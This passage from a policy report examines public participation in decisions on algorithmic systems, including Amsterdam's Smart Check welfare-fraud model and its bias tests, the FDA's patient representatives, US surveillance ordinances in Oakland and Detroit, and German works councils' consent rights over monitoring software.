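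The city later gave versions of the model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to their joint investigation, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. They left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes.

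Applicants who scored above 0.56 went forward for further checks, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Investigators had relied partly on subjective judgement when they labelled the old cases used to train the model, so it could learn their prejudices. More than half of those cases were also labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model was likely to flag too many people.

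### What the council objected to

City staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings with it. Anke van der Vliet, a long-serving member, told the journalists, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises the council's reasons. The model used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. Finally, it considered the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would be processing everyone's personal data to find very few people. The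 3% roughly fits the city's own figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7% and investigators found nothing in more than half of their cases.

The team removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The city and the journalists credit the council with the change in variables. This is better evidence of influence than anything from the Allegheny meetings, because we know what the objection was, which part of the design changed, and that the change came before the launch.

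But the council had asked the city to stop, and its objection about proportionality applied as much to a model with 15 variables as to one with more. The city carried on, and the council stopped engaging with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to support Smart Check. The members' argument about a 3% fraud rate was hardly emotional, though he may have been right that no version would have satisfied them.

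The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Elected city councillors had no vote on it and learned of it only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council advised against it.

### The bias tests

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts tested the first working model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

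The analysts first had to decide what would count as fair, and they chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It wrongly flagged about 14 of every 100 applicants with Dutch nationality and 18 of every 100 without, so non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. But on another common measure, the model looked harsher on Dutch applicants. Of the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 33% of the others.

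Both calculations are correct. If the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, making one measure equal will generally make another less equal. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That is a sensible reason, but it is a value judgement, and the Participation Council had left before the results showed how much the choice of measure mattered.

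To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each old case counted in training. Cases that had warranted investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The reverse applied to cases that had not. In tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly.

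The table shows whom each process was more likely to flag wrongly, according to Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center.

| Process | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

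### The pilot

The reweighted model had also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, so the city tried it on real applications in 2023. Residents could read in the national Algorithm Register's entry on *Researchworthiness* that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics". They could also read that an investigator would check each flag and another employee would make the final decision.

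The pilot processed nearly 1,600 applications and ended in August. The city says it began in April, but Lighthouse says it began in June. The investigations now had real consequences for applicants, so the pilot was a deployment, even though the city regarded it as a test.

The sources disagree about how well the model worked. Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying cases that deserved investigation. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it rests on detailed results that the city calculated from the applicants' data. But the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

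The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a gap of that size would arise fairly often by chance. The city could therefore have found a worrying difference and still been unable to tell whether the model discriminated. The project team wanted about another year of testing, which might have settled the question but would have meant scoring more applicants with a model that might be treating them unfairly.

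Lighthouse suggests that some of the poor performance arose because the score needed to trigger an investigation was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the pilot. The stated reason was that the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias".

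The pilot's results were probably decisive. The Participation Council had given its advice more than a year before the launch, but the launch went ahead. The project ended about three months after the pilot, for a reason based on the pilot's results. If the results had been good, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's objection to using so much personal data would have been just as strong.

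The council may still have made bad results more politically damaging for the alderman. He said that some parties would "rightly" have criticised him, and the council had put its warning in writing. But he had other reasons to be nervous. In 2021, the national government had fallen over a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Early in November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, also recommended ending Smart Check. It is impossible to separate the council's influence from these pressures.

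Open Research Amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the model and that elected councillors shared the Participation Council's concerns when they ended the project. However, the elected council's vote on 17 April 2024 confirmed the decision of the alderman, who had stopped the pilot almost five months earlier. On the outcome scale, the Participation Council counts as having changed the design, but the system was withdrawn mainly because of the pilot.

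Following the council's advice in 2022 would have saved some of the roughly €535,000 the city estimates it spent, and applicants would have avoided the pilot. It would also have left the caseworkers in charge, though the city's analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The caseworkers are now in charge again, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

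### The end of the Participation Council

The council did not last much longer than Smart Check. On 12 December 2023 the city's executive proposed abolishing it, and elected councillors agreed on 24 January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) says that an evaluation had found that the participation system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. The council dealt with all of welfare policy, so the timing is weak evidence of retaliation.

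For the next year the city consulted claimants' organisations without a by-law. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a smaller Advisory Council of six to twelve members. The old council had nominated its own members for the executive to appoint. The executive chose the new council's first members itself, and a committee made up equally of executive appointees and council members now nominates replacements. The executive also appoints the chair, who runs the council's internal meetings but has no vote. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, which the city says gives other people a turn.

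Members get more help than before. Officials arrange meetings, explain policy and draft the council's advice according to its wishes. This makes it easier for people with little time or committee experience to take part, but it also gives city staff some control over how criticism of the city is worded.

In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened the advisory council to former recipients, professionals and others whom the executive considers to have relevant experience. The city aims for at least six members who are recipients or represent claimants' organisations, but it no longer reserves seats for recipients themselves.

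### Patients at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has involved patients in its work for more than three decades. Its Patient Representative Program grew out of protests by AIDS activists, who wanted a say in how the agency judged treatments they urgently needed.

Hudson Valley Press' *The AIDS Crisis and FDA, 30 Years Later* describes activists who flew in from San Francisco to speak at a hearing of an FDA advisory committee. The hearing was scheduled for 8:30 a.m., before the company and the FDA presented their data, so the activists had to comment on evidence they hadn't seen. Some blew whistles and shouted during meetings. The committee's executive director, Lee Zwanziger, moved the hearing to later in the day, after the presentations.

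Patients then gained formal roles. The FDA dates the first patient representative on an advisory committee to 1993, though another FDA timeline gives 1991. Eleven representatives served without a vote on cancer-related committees in 1995 and 1996. The FDA gave patient representatives full voting rights in December 1996. Since 2001 they have also advised the staff who review products, so they can raise a problem without waiting for a public meeting.

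The FDA recruits patient representatives as it needs them, for conditions such as haemophilia, ovarian cancer and type 1 diabetes. It requires them to be US citizens with personal experience of the disease, as a patient or main caregiver, and to know about most of the treatments for it. They must also be able to represent other patients objectively and speak in public. The agency trains them, checks them for conflicts of interest and usually appoints them as temporary government employees, which allows them to see confidential information. On an older web page, the FDA promises to reimburse their travel, lodging and daily expenses.

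The programme gave patients a larger role, but its effect on particular decisions is much less clear. A representative has one vote among many on a committee, and the FDA can reject the committee's advice. In November 2020, for example, a committee voted heavily against the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, but the agency approved it the following June. Representatives may have more influence when they talk to reviewers about which side effects patients would tolerate or what a trial should measure, but those conversations are mostly private. To measure the programme's effect, someone would have to compare what representatives advised with what the agency did, as researchers have done for comments on federal rules.

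### A proposal to copy the programme

In June 2026 the technology policy researcher Anna Lenhart proposed a similar programme for AI in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026). A "decision subject" is the person a decision applies to, such as a job applicant or someone seeking a housing voucher. Lenhart makes three recommendations:

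- The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, would appoint decision subjects as temporary employees. They would advise on risks, tests before a contract is awarded and how to monitor the system afterwards.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in drafting proposals for international AI standards, once it begins work on particular uses such as hiring or education.
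- Congress would add such programmes to new AI laws, using wording based on a 2012 law about patients' role at the FDA.

Agencies would recruit through organisations that already know the people affected. For hiring software, they could ask job centres and libraries to suggest people who had looked for work through automated systems. Representatives would receive training in how the agency works and how to contribute confidently alongside academics and industry experts. Lenhart also wants each pilot to include an evaluation of whether the representatives affected final decisions, which would provide the kind of evidence that is hard to find for the FDA.

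The comparison with medicine is most useful for choosing what to measure. Patients can tell the FDA which outcomes a drug trial should track, and people affected by an AI system could help choose how to measure its fairness. In Amsterdam, they could have discussed whether it was worse for a group to face more needless investigations overall or for a larger share of the suspicions about its members to be wrong.

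An advisory council works less well when its members don't want the product at all. Most patients on an FDA committee hope for a treatment that works, so they share at least one aim with the company. A welfare applicant gains little from a better fraud model, apart from a lower chance of a needless investigation. Lenhart's representatives would join when an agency was already buying a system. Unless they could also question the decision to buy one, they might spend their time improving software they don't want the agency to have.

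Most AI systems in the United States also don't need anything equivalent to FDA approval. A company generally can't sell a new drug without that approval, so advice to the FDA concerns a decision that affects the whole market. A federal buyer can only decline to buy an AI system for its own use. Lenhart hopes that companies would apply the government's requirements to their other products too, which seems plausible when they sell the same software to the government and to other customers. Employers and the state agencies that run many benefits could still buy a version that no representative had examined.

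### Co-optation, representation and ignored advice

A council that depends on an agency for money, information and appointments may become reluctant to criticise it. The Participation Council avoided this when it advised against the project and then refused to keep helping with it. But the city then chose a measure of fairness, reweighted the data and designed the pilot without the council, and could still describe the council's participation as crucial. A council may have more influence if it records its opposition to a system and keeps commenting on the details, provided the city has to publish both.

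FDA representatives face a less obvious pressure, because the agency selects them partly for their objectivity and knowledge of treatments. These qualities are useful in an adviser, but selecting for them might have excluded the activists who blew whistles. The conflict-of-interest checks also focus on a person's own finances, so they may miss divided loyalties in someone whose patient group takes money from drug companies. Under Lenhart's draft law, agencies would look for decision subjects with little or no financial interest in AI companies, a test with the same limitation.

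A small group also can't include everyone. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and the Participation Council had 15 seats. Lenhart answers that good representatives bring their community's experience as well as their own, as many patients do through online forums. That is more likely for people who share a diagnosis and look for each other than for people rejected by the same hiring software, who may not know they have anything in common.

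If AI programmes copied the FDA's citizenship rule, they would exclude non-citizens, who are sometimes the people a system treats worst. Smart Check's first version, for example, was harshest on people without Dutch nationality. In the United States, a similar rule would exclude many of the people who know most about how immigration software treats applicants. Agencies could partly solve this by consulting non-citizens without hiring them, but those people might not get the access to confidential test results that employees get.

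That access also limits representatives, who can't discuss a vendor's secret data with the people they represent. The Participation Council's regular meetings with the head of the welfare department were normally public, with the papers available beforehand, so other recipients could follow the discussion.

All these bodies can be ignored. The FDA's committees at least vote in public, so people can see when the agency goes against a committee's vote. Lenhart's draft law would require agencies to seek decision subjects' views, but it doesn't give representatives a vote or require agencies to respond to them. In its guidelines for participation in AI projects, published on Open Research Amsterdam, the city of Amsterdam acknowledges that some decisions will go against what residents said and promises to explain its choices "honestly and clearly".

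A stronger rule would require the executive to publicly answer an advisory council's objections before the executive starts a pilot. If the council has advised against the system altogether, its letter could also go directly to elected councillors, and the launch could be delayed until they have debated it. This would have brought the question to Amsterdam's councillors in spring 2022, before the city had run the model on any live applications.

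## Public hearings and council votes on police surveillance

Amsterdam's elected councillors learned about Smart Check a year after the Participation Council had advised against it. Some American cities have laws meant to prevent such late notice about police technology. These laws require councillors to hear from the public and vote before the police can buy or use a gunshot detector, a licence-plate reader or similar equipment.

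Many of these laws follow Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a model that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began promoting in 2016. About 25 cities and counties had passed a version by 2021. The current text, the ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024), would have councils give public input "significant weight" before they decide. Austin's council adopted a surveillance ordinance 10–0 in April 2026, according to the local tracking site Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

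On paper, these laws are stronger than anything in Canada's directive or the GDPR because they combine a public hearing with the power to stop the surveillance. People under surveillance depend on elected councillors to use that power, and those councillors also answer to everyone else.

### How the procedure works

NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, found that most of these laws require an impact report and a use policy for each new technology, and that almost all require elected officials to approve it. Oakland, California, has one of the most detailed versions. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out these steps:

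1. Before city staff apply for a grant or ask companies for proposals, they notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, a volunteer body, which discusses the plan at its next meeting.
2. Staff write an impact report, which covers the technology's likely effects, and a use policy, which sets binding rules for using it.
3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one.
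4. The council considers the documents and the commission's advice at a public meeting, then votes.
5. Staff report on the technology every year, and the council decides whether the city may keep using it.

The first step avoids the problem in Allegheny County, where the public meetings came after the contract. The impact report must also list the alternatives staff considered, including ones without any technology, and explain why each is inadequate. It must describe any failures or abuses in other places that have used the same product. Residents can check these claims without understanding how the software works.

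The council may approve a technology only if it concludes that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the plan will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective. The test is demanding, but the councillors apply it themselves, and they have no common unit for comparing a recovered car with residents' discomfort at having their movements recorded.

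Oakland's rules deal with later changes better than most impact assessments do. Police need a new vote to use a technology for a new purpose or in a new place. The annual report covers complaints, costs, data sharing and, unless the commission waives this, the race of each person on whom police used the technology. If the council decides the benefits no longer outweigh the costs, the city must stop using the technology.

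Anyone can sue Oakland for breaking the ordinance. Someone the city has watched unlawfully can recover at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays the legal fees of anyone who wins. Such strong enforcement is unusual. NACDL found that only some places had enforcement mechanisms, and that in three of them courts could exclude evidence police had gathered in violation of the law. Lawfare, a legal website, called these laws promising in an early review but warned that vendors could still use secrecy agreements to avoid scrutiny. Oakland's ordinance voids any such agreement that conflicts with its disclosure rules.

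### What Oakland's commission achieved

The commission grew out of a dispute over Oakland's planned Domain Awareness Center, which would have combined live feeds from cameras and sensors around the city and its port. Residents organised against it, and in 2014 the council restricted it to the port. The city set up the permanent commission in January 2016 and passed the surveillance ordinance in May 2018.

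The commission's clearest successes are bans that its own members proposed. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *May 2 Meeting Packet* (2019) lists a proposal by two commissioners, Hofer and Patterson, to prohibit facial recognition, and the council adopted a ban that summer. A year later the same two proposed bans on predictive policing and on biometric surveillance beyond facial recognition, according to the commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020). The council adopted both in January 2021. The city may no longer use software that forecasts where crime will happen or who is likely to be involved, though it may still map past crimes.

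Volunteers persuaded elected officials to ban whole categories of AI, a result near the top of the outcome scale. However, the bans did not come from a hearing on something the police wanted to buy, so they are better evidence for letting a commission set its own agenda than for the five-step procedure.

The ordinance also lets police use an unapproved technology in an emergency, if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or that evidence about such a danger is about to be destroyed. They must normally return the equipment within seven days and report to the commission. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC Feb. 6th Agenda Packet* (2020) contains both a police report on emergency drone flights and a proposed drone policy, so police had flown drones before the council approved any rules for them. A second exception covers events of 10,000 or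 more people that might attract national media attention and lead to an emergency. That could include a large protest, where people may have the most reason to worry about police cameras.

The commission has also struggled to get information. In 2021 Secure Justice, a non-profit run by the commission's chair, sued the city, claiming that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for. Pandey and Saxena note that the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue such requests. If the police are slow to respond, the commission has less of its 90-day review period left to assess a technology.

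### Facial recognition in Detroit

Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017, four years before the city had a surveillance ordinance. Public records show that the city council approved the $1,048,444 contract with the company DataWorks Plus, contrary to what Pandey and Saxena write. The approval is dated 25 July 2017 in *City Resolution 2017-18* (2017), from the Detroit Financial Review Commission, the state body that then supervised the city's finances. The contract is item 12 on a list of 38, and the council approved janitorial services and pavement repairs on the same day. Councillors could have stopped the purchase, but nothing required the police to explain beforehand what the software might do to residents.

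The police then used the software for almost two years without a finished policy. According to Hicks and White's (2019) *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5*, written for the city's civilian police board, the department submitted draft rules in January 2019, withdrew them in June for "technical refinements" and returned in August with a version that excluded live video. Hicks and White recommended further limits, including a ban on use for immigration enforcement. Residents had been raising concerns at the board's weekly meetings, which probably contributed to the removal of live video, although the department gave a technical reason.

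When Detroit's facial recognition contract came up for renewal in September 2020, opponents had been protesting for months. Police had wrongly arrested at least two people after false matches. At the council's meeting, 32 people spoke, most of them against the contract, according to the radio station WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*. Tawana Petty, a resident and activist, said police were using racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate said crime victims wanted police to have every available tool, according to WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition* (2020). The council voted six to three, by Metro Times' count, to pay $220,000 for two more years of maintenance.

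A vote against the contract might not have stopped the searches. Two days before the meeting, Ikonomova (2020) reported in *Detroit will continue to use facial recognition regardless of council vote* that city and police officials said they could keep using the software because Detroit had bought it outright. The council was voting only on upgrades, maintenance and licensing. Oakland's ordinance avoids this problem by requiring approval for use as well as purchase.

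Detroit police now use facial recognition software much less. A captain told the council in 2020 that it had produced 64 matches in 106 uses and contributed to 12 arrests, according to Vice's *Detroit Extends Contract of Facial Recognition Program That Doesn’t Work*. In 2025 police ran nine searches, only one of which produced a lead, according to police board figures reported by BridgeDetroit. Between those years, the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, one of the people police had wrongly arrested, and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a match alone. The settlement may have restrained the police more than any council vote did, but it came only after the software had harmed someone.

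### Detroit's ordinance and the gunshot sensors

Detroit passed its Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance in 2021. The City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025) explains that a department must write a specification report and get council approval before it acquires any new surveillance technology. The report must be online at least 14 days before the first hearing. Councillors must also find that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any community or group.

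Petty had helped develop the ordinance but withdrew her support because police had obtained too many exceptions. One exception lets departments bypass the procedure in "exigent circumstances", which the ordinance doesn't define. BridgeDetroit reported that officials could discuss such cases in private. Oakland's ordinance defines the term broadly, but a judge could still apply the definition.

The main legal test of the ordinance involved ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and sends its location to the police. Detroit had used it in parts of two precincts since 2020, and in 2022 the police asked to extend the contract and cover more of the city. Councillors began discussing the requests in June, but the police didn't post the specification report until 28 September, the day after the council approved the extension and about two weeks before it approved the expansion.

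Residents sued, and the city argued that it didn't need new approval for a technology it already had. A trial judge ruled in the city's favour in 2023. Other purchases went ahead under the same reading of the law. For example, BridgeDetroit (2023) reported that the council had approved police fingerprint scanners without a specification report because officers had used similar devices since 2018.

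The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected that reading in October 2025, after the sensors had been operating in the new areas for years. In *Eagan v City of Detroit*, Judge Swartzle (2025) held that an earlier approval counts only if the council gave it under the ordinance, and that the city had repeatedly broken the 14-day rule. But the court did not cancel the contracts. It noted that the police had held meaningful discussions with residents before the votes, and that the ordinance might not provide any remedy for late posting, a question it left to the trial court.

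The ruling is still useful to affected people. Detroit's ordinance doesn't say who can sue, so residents had to show that the sensors harmed them differently from other citizens. Swartzle accepted that constant surveillance met this test, because people elsewhere in Detroit didn't live under it.

Publishing a report on time might not have informed many people. BridgeDetroit found that nearly all the residents who spoke in favour of a $5 million licence-plate-reader contract in 2023 thought the cameras would reduce speeding, although the police explained in their report that officers couldn't use them for traffic enforcement. BridgeDetroit also couldn't find any of the required annual reports online. Without them, residents had no easy way to check whether the technology was doing what the police had promised.

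### The vote in June 2026

Opponents almost blocked the ShotSpotter contract when it came up again in 2026. All three members of the council's public safety committee recommended refusing a nine-month extension costing about $2.1 million, but the full council approved it by five votes to four on 30 June, the day the old contract expired (Dailey, 2026, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech, after*). Tate, a longtime supporter, voted against it because of the price, while another councillor who had opposed the 2022 expansion voted for it.

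Public comment lasted about two hours. Lakeisha Brooks, whose seven-year-old son had been shot, told councillors he would have died if ShotSpotter had not brought the police quickly. An assistant police chief described a case in which nobody had called 911, but officers responding to an alert found a wounded person alive. Opponents cited the vendor's figures for 2024 and 2025, which showed that police had responded to 24,225 incidents and found shell casings in just over 12% of them, witnesses in just over 2%, and a victim who needed aid in less than 1%.

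Those figures are inconclusive. Missing casings don't prove that an alert was false, since revolvers don't eject them. Even 1% of 24,225 would be about 240 incidents, which is a lot of injured people, though callers may have reported many of them anyway. Councillors needed to know how many victims police would have reached late or not at all without the sensors. They also still had no list of wrongful arrests and lawsuits involving the system, which one member had requested in May. They could have refused to vote until they got it, but the sensors would then have been switched off that night.

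### How often councils refuse

No one seems to have published a count of approvals and refusals across the cities with these laws, so we can't give a reliable refusal rate. A few prominent votes show how councils have used their power, but they drew attention because people disagreed about them. The refusal rate would probably be lower across all votes, including routine approvals, than among these prominent ones.

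| City and technology | Vote | Already in use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, facial recognition | July 2017 | No | Approved |
| Detroit, facial recognition | September 2020 | Yes | Renewed, 6–3 |
| San Diego, streetlight cameras with plate readers | August 2023 | Cameras used until 2020 | Approved against the advisory board's advice |
| Seattle, street cameras and a real-time crime centre | October 2024 | No | Approved, 6–3, against advisers' recommendation |
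| Denver, licence-plate readers | May 2025 | Yes | Extension refused, but the mayor kept the cameras |
| Oakland, licence-plate readers | December 2025 | Yes | Approved against the commission's advice |
| Santa Cruz, licence-plate readers | January 2026 | Yes | Contract ended |
| Detroit, gunshot sensors | June 2026 | Yes | Extended, 5–4, against the committee's advice |

Councils in San Diego, Seattle and Oakland all overruled the bodies they had set up to advise them, though the advice may still have led to tighter rules on how police store or share data. A surveillance commission has much the same weakness as Amsterdam's Participation Council, but elected officials have to overrule it in public, and voters can see who did.

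San Diego also turned off its cameras for a while, though not because of a council vote. The city had installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and sensors, saying they would save energy and improve traffic and parking. People later discovered that police were using the footage to investigate crimes. In September 2020, after a backlash, the mayor had the cameras and sensors switched off until the city had a surveillance ordinance, according to Cities Today. This counts as a withdrawal on the outcome scale, but it happened after deployment and because of public anger, before any formal procedure existed.

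### Licence-plate readers in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent opposition has been to licence-plate readers, particularly those made by the company Flock Safety. Its AI-powered cameras photograph passing vehicles and let police search for a car across many places. Many residents fear that federal immigration officers will use the data. In January 2026, speakers told Detroit's council that several cities had cancelled Flock contracts, and BridgeDetroit reported that councillors were trying to keep the city's surveillance data from immigration enforcement.

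Austin's programme ended in June 2025 without a vote, after the city manager withdrew a proposed renewal that faced opposition. In May 2025, Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension, but the mayor then signed a contract small enough not to need its approval. Spending thresholds can therefore let a mayor bypass the council. Oakland's ordinance avoids this problem because it applies even when the city gets a technology for free.

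All these decisions concerned cameras that were already recording drivers. It may be easier to oppose a system once it is running, because people can point to actual searches and data sharing instead of predicting them. But the drivers recorded before these decisions had no say, and ending a contract doesn't recover data that police have already shared.

In a 2018 statement, Ozer, then a director at the ACLU of California, reported that Alameda, San Pablo and Culver City had turned down licence-plate-reader contracts with a company that shared data with immigration enforcement. None of the three was on Ozer's list of places in California with a surveillance ordinance. An ordinary vote on a contract can be enough if councillors and residents know what the contract involves. Giving them that information is the main thing an impact report adds.

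### Delay and exemptions

Police reasonably complain about the time these procedures take. Oakland's ordinance covers technology the city already owned as well as new purchases, so staff had to write reports on a long list of equipment and submit at least one a month. In 2021 the council exempted police dispatch and records systems because it judged that they posed no significant risk to civil liberties. Exemptions like this can help a volunteer commission as much as the police, by leaving it more time for the technologies people are worried about.

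San Diego's ordinance took a long time to pass. The council first voted on it in November 2020, and it returned in June 2022 after negotiations with city unions that produced no changes, according to the San Diego Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022). Gizmodo reported that police then obtained an exemption for staff working on behalf of federal agencies and a cap on the legal fees that residents could recover if they sued. The cap could discourage lawyers from taking cases for people who can't afford to pay them.

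The council later weakened the ordinance further by exempting security cameras at public facilities from review by the volunteer oversight board, along with a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also use, according to Courthouse News. Reviewing every camera outside a public building may well be a waste of time, but exempting the database is harder to justify because residents who fear immigration enforcement would want to know who can search it.

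Residents sometimes support surveillance, and a procedure that gives them a say has to allow for that. Another Lawfare article examined five cities where proposed ordinances had stalled and found that cameras dominated the debate in four. At a 2018 hearing in Hartford, Connecticut, a dozen residents opposed the ordinance and asked for more police cameras. Some of them may have misunderstood the proposal, as a St. Louis alderwoman did when she opposed her city's ordinance because she believed it would ban cameras.

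### When the majority is not being watched

A council vote can do little to protect a neighbourhood if most voters live elsewhere. ShotSpotter was concentrated in certain Detroit precincts, so residents of other areas could support it without having microphones on their own streets. Immigrants without citizenship, who are particularly likely to suffer from some kinds of surveillance, generally can't vote for councillors.

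Residents of the neighbourhoods under surveillance also disagree with each other. One councillor asked how many of ShotSpotter's opponents lived in Detroit or had been directly affected by gun violence. Brooks and the residents who sued have all had reason to care about what happens when police respond to an alert. Neither side speaks for everyone affected, and a hearing at least lets councillors listen to both.

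Detroit requires a finding on disparate impact to protect minorities, but the council itself decides whether a technology passes. The residents' lawsuit challenged the timing and content of the police's report, not the council's judgement about the sensors' effects. If a court checks only whether officials followed the procedure, a majority could still approve a discriminatory system by following it.

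A city could give more weight to the people under surveillance by requiring separate approval from the councillors whose districts would have the sensors. This would be awkward for technology that covers a whole city, and it could let one councillor block something that many local residents want. Bans and enforceable limits on use may protect small groups better, because police have to obey them whichever way the next vote goes. Oakland also gives any person the right to sue, so someone without a vote can still enforce the rules.

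## Works councils and the power to withhold consent

Employees under surveillance at work can elect their own representatives, whereas city councillors who vote on police surveillance also answer to people who aren't being watched. In Germany, an employer usually needs the agreement of its employees' representatives before it introduces software that could monitor staff.

The representatives sit on a works council, which the employees of a workplace elect every four years. The council is separate from any trade union, though many of its members belong to one. Any workplace with at least five permanent employees can have a council, but nobody has to set one up. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has one, although most large companies do. Public employees elect staff councils, which have similar rights under separate laws.

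### Which systems need agreement

The Works Constitution Act lists subjects on which an employer can't act alone. Section 87(1) no. 6 covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation. The Federal Labour Court reads this very broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way.

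Nearly all workplace software keeps some record of its users. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, estimates that 80% of IT applications could reveal something about a user's performance or behaviour. Keßenich writes in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* that a works council's right to withhold consent applies in principle to AI applications too.

However, the right concerns surveillance, and employees fear many other things from AI. The council has a say over a translation program that logs its users, but it may have none, at least under this provision, if the program replaces half the translators and records nothing about them.

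Job applicants get some indirect protection. Under the Act, a company needs the council's approval for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including guidelines drafted with AI. But applicants didn't elect the council, and it may care more about the people who already work there.

### From the first plan to a binding award

The employer must tell the works council "in due time" about plans to use AI in working procedures. It must also consult the council early enough for its suggestions and objections to influence those plans. The council can ask for any documents it needs.

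It can also call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. A council normally has to show that it needs one, but when it has to assess AI, the Act treats the expert as necessary. The council and the employer still have to agree on details such as the fee. This right would have helped the residents in Providence who couldn't follow the official's account of land costs.

If the employer and the works council agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the employer directly. Employees can't give up their rights under it unless the council consents. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but on subjects such as monitoring, its terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

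If the employer and the works council can't agree, either side can take the matter to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair, or a labour court picks one if they can't. The members first vote without the chair. If the vote is tied, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The committee's decision, called an award, takes the place of an agreement between the two sides. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the committee's powers.

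The council's refusal is not final, because the committee can approve a system that every council member opposes. But the council can stop the employer from going ahead alone and force a decision by the committee, where the employer has no majority. Boycotting the committee doesn't help either side, since the members who attend can decide without the others.

An employer that launches the system without following this process risks an injunction. The Federal Labour Court has recognised since 1994 that a works council can ask a court to stop an employer from violating its rights under section 87. In urgent cases, the council can seek an interim order within days or weeks. An employer that signs a software contract before talking to the council may therefore have to pay for software it can't use.

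Employers also use conciliation committees. Bird & Bird's *Establishment of a conciliation committee for the introduction of an IT system* describes a case in which a group works council refused to negotiate over a cloud system for recording working hours because it thought other councils in the company were responsible. The parent company went to the Bonn Labour Court, which ordered a committee in October 2024.

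### One agreement, clause by clause

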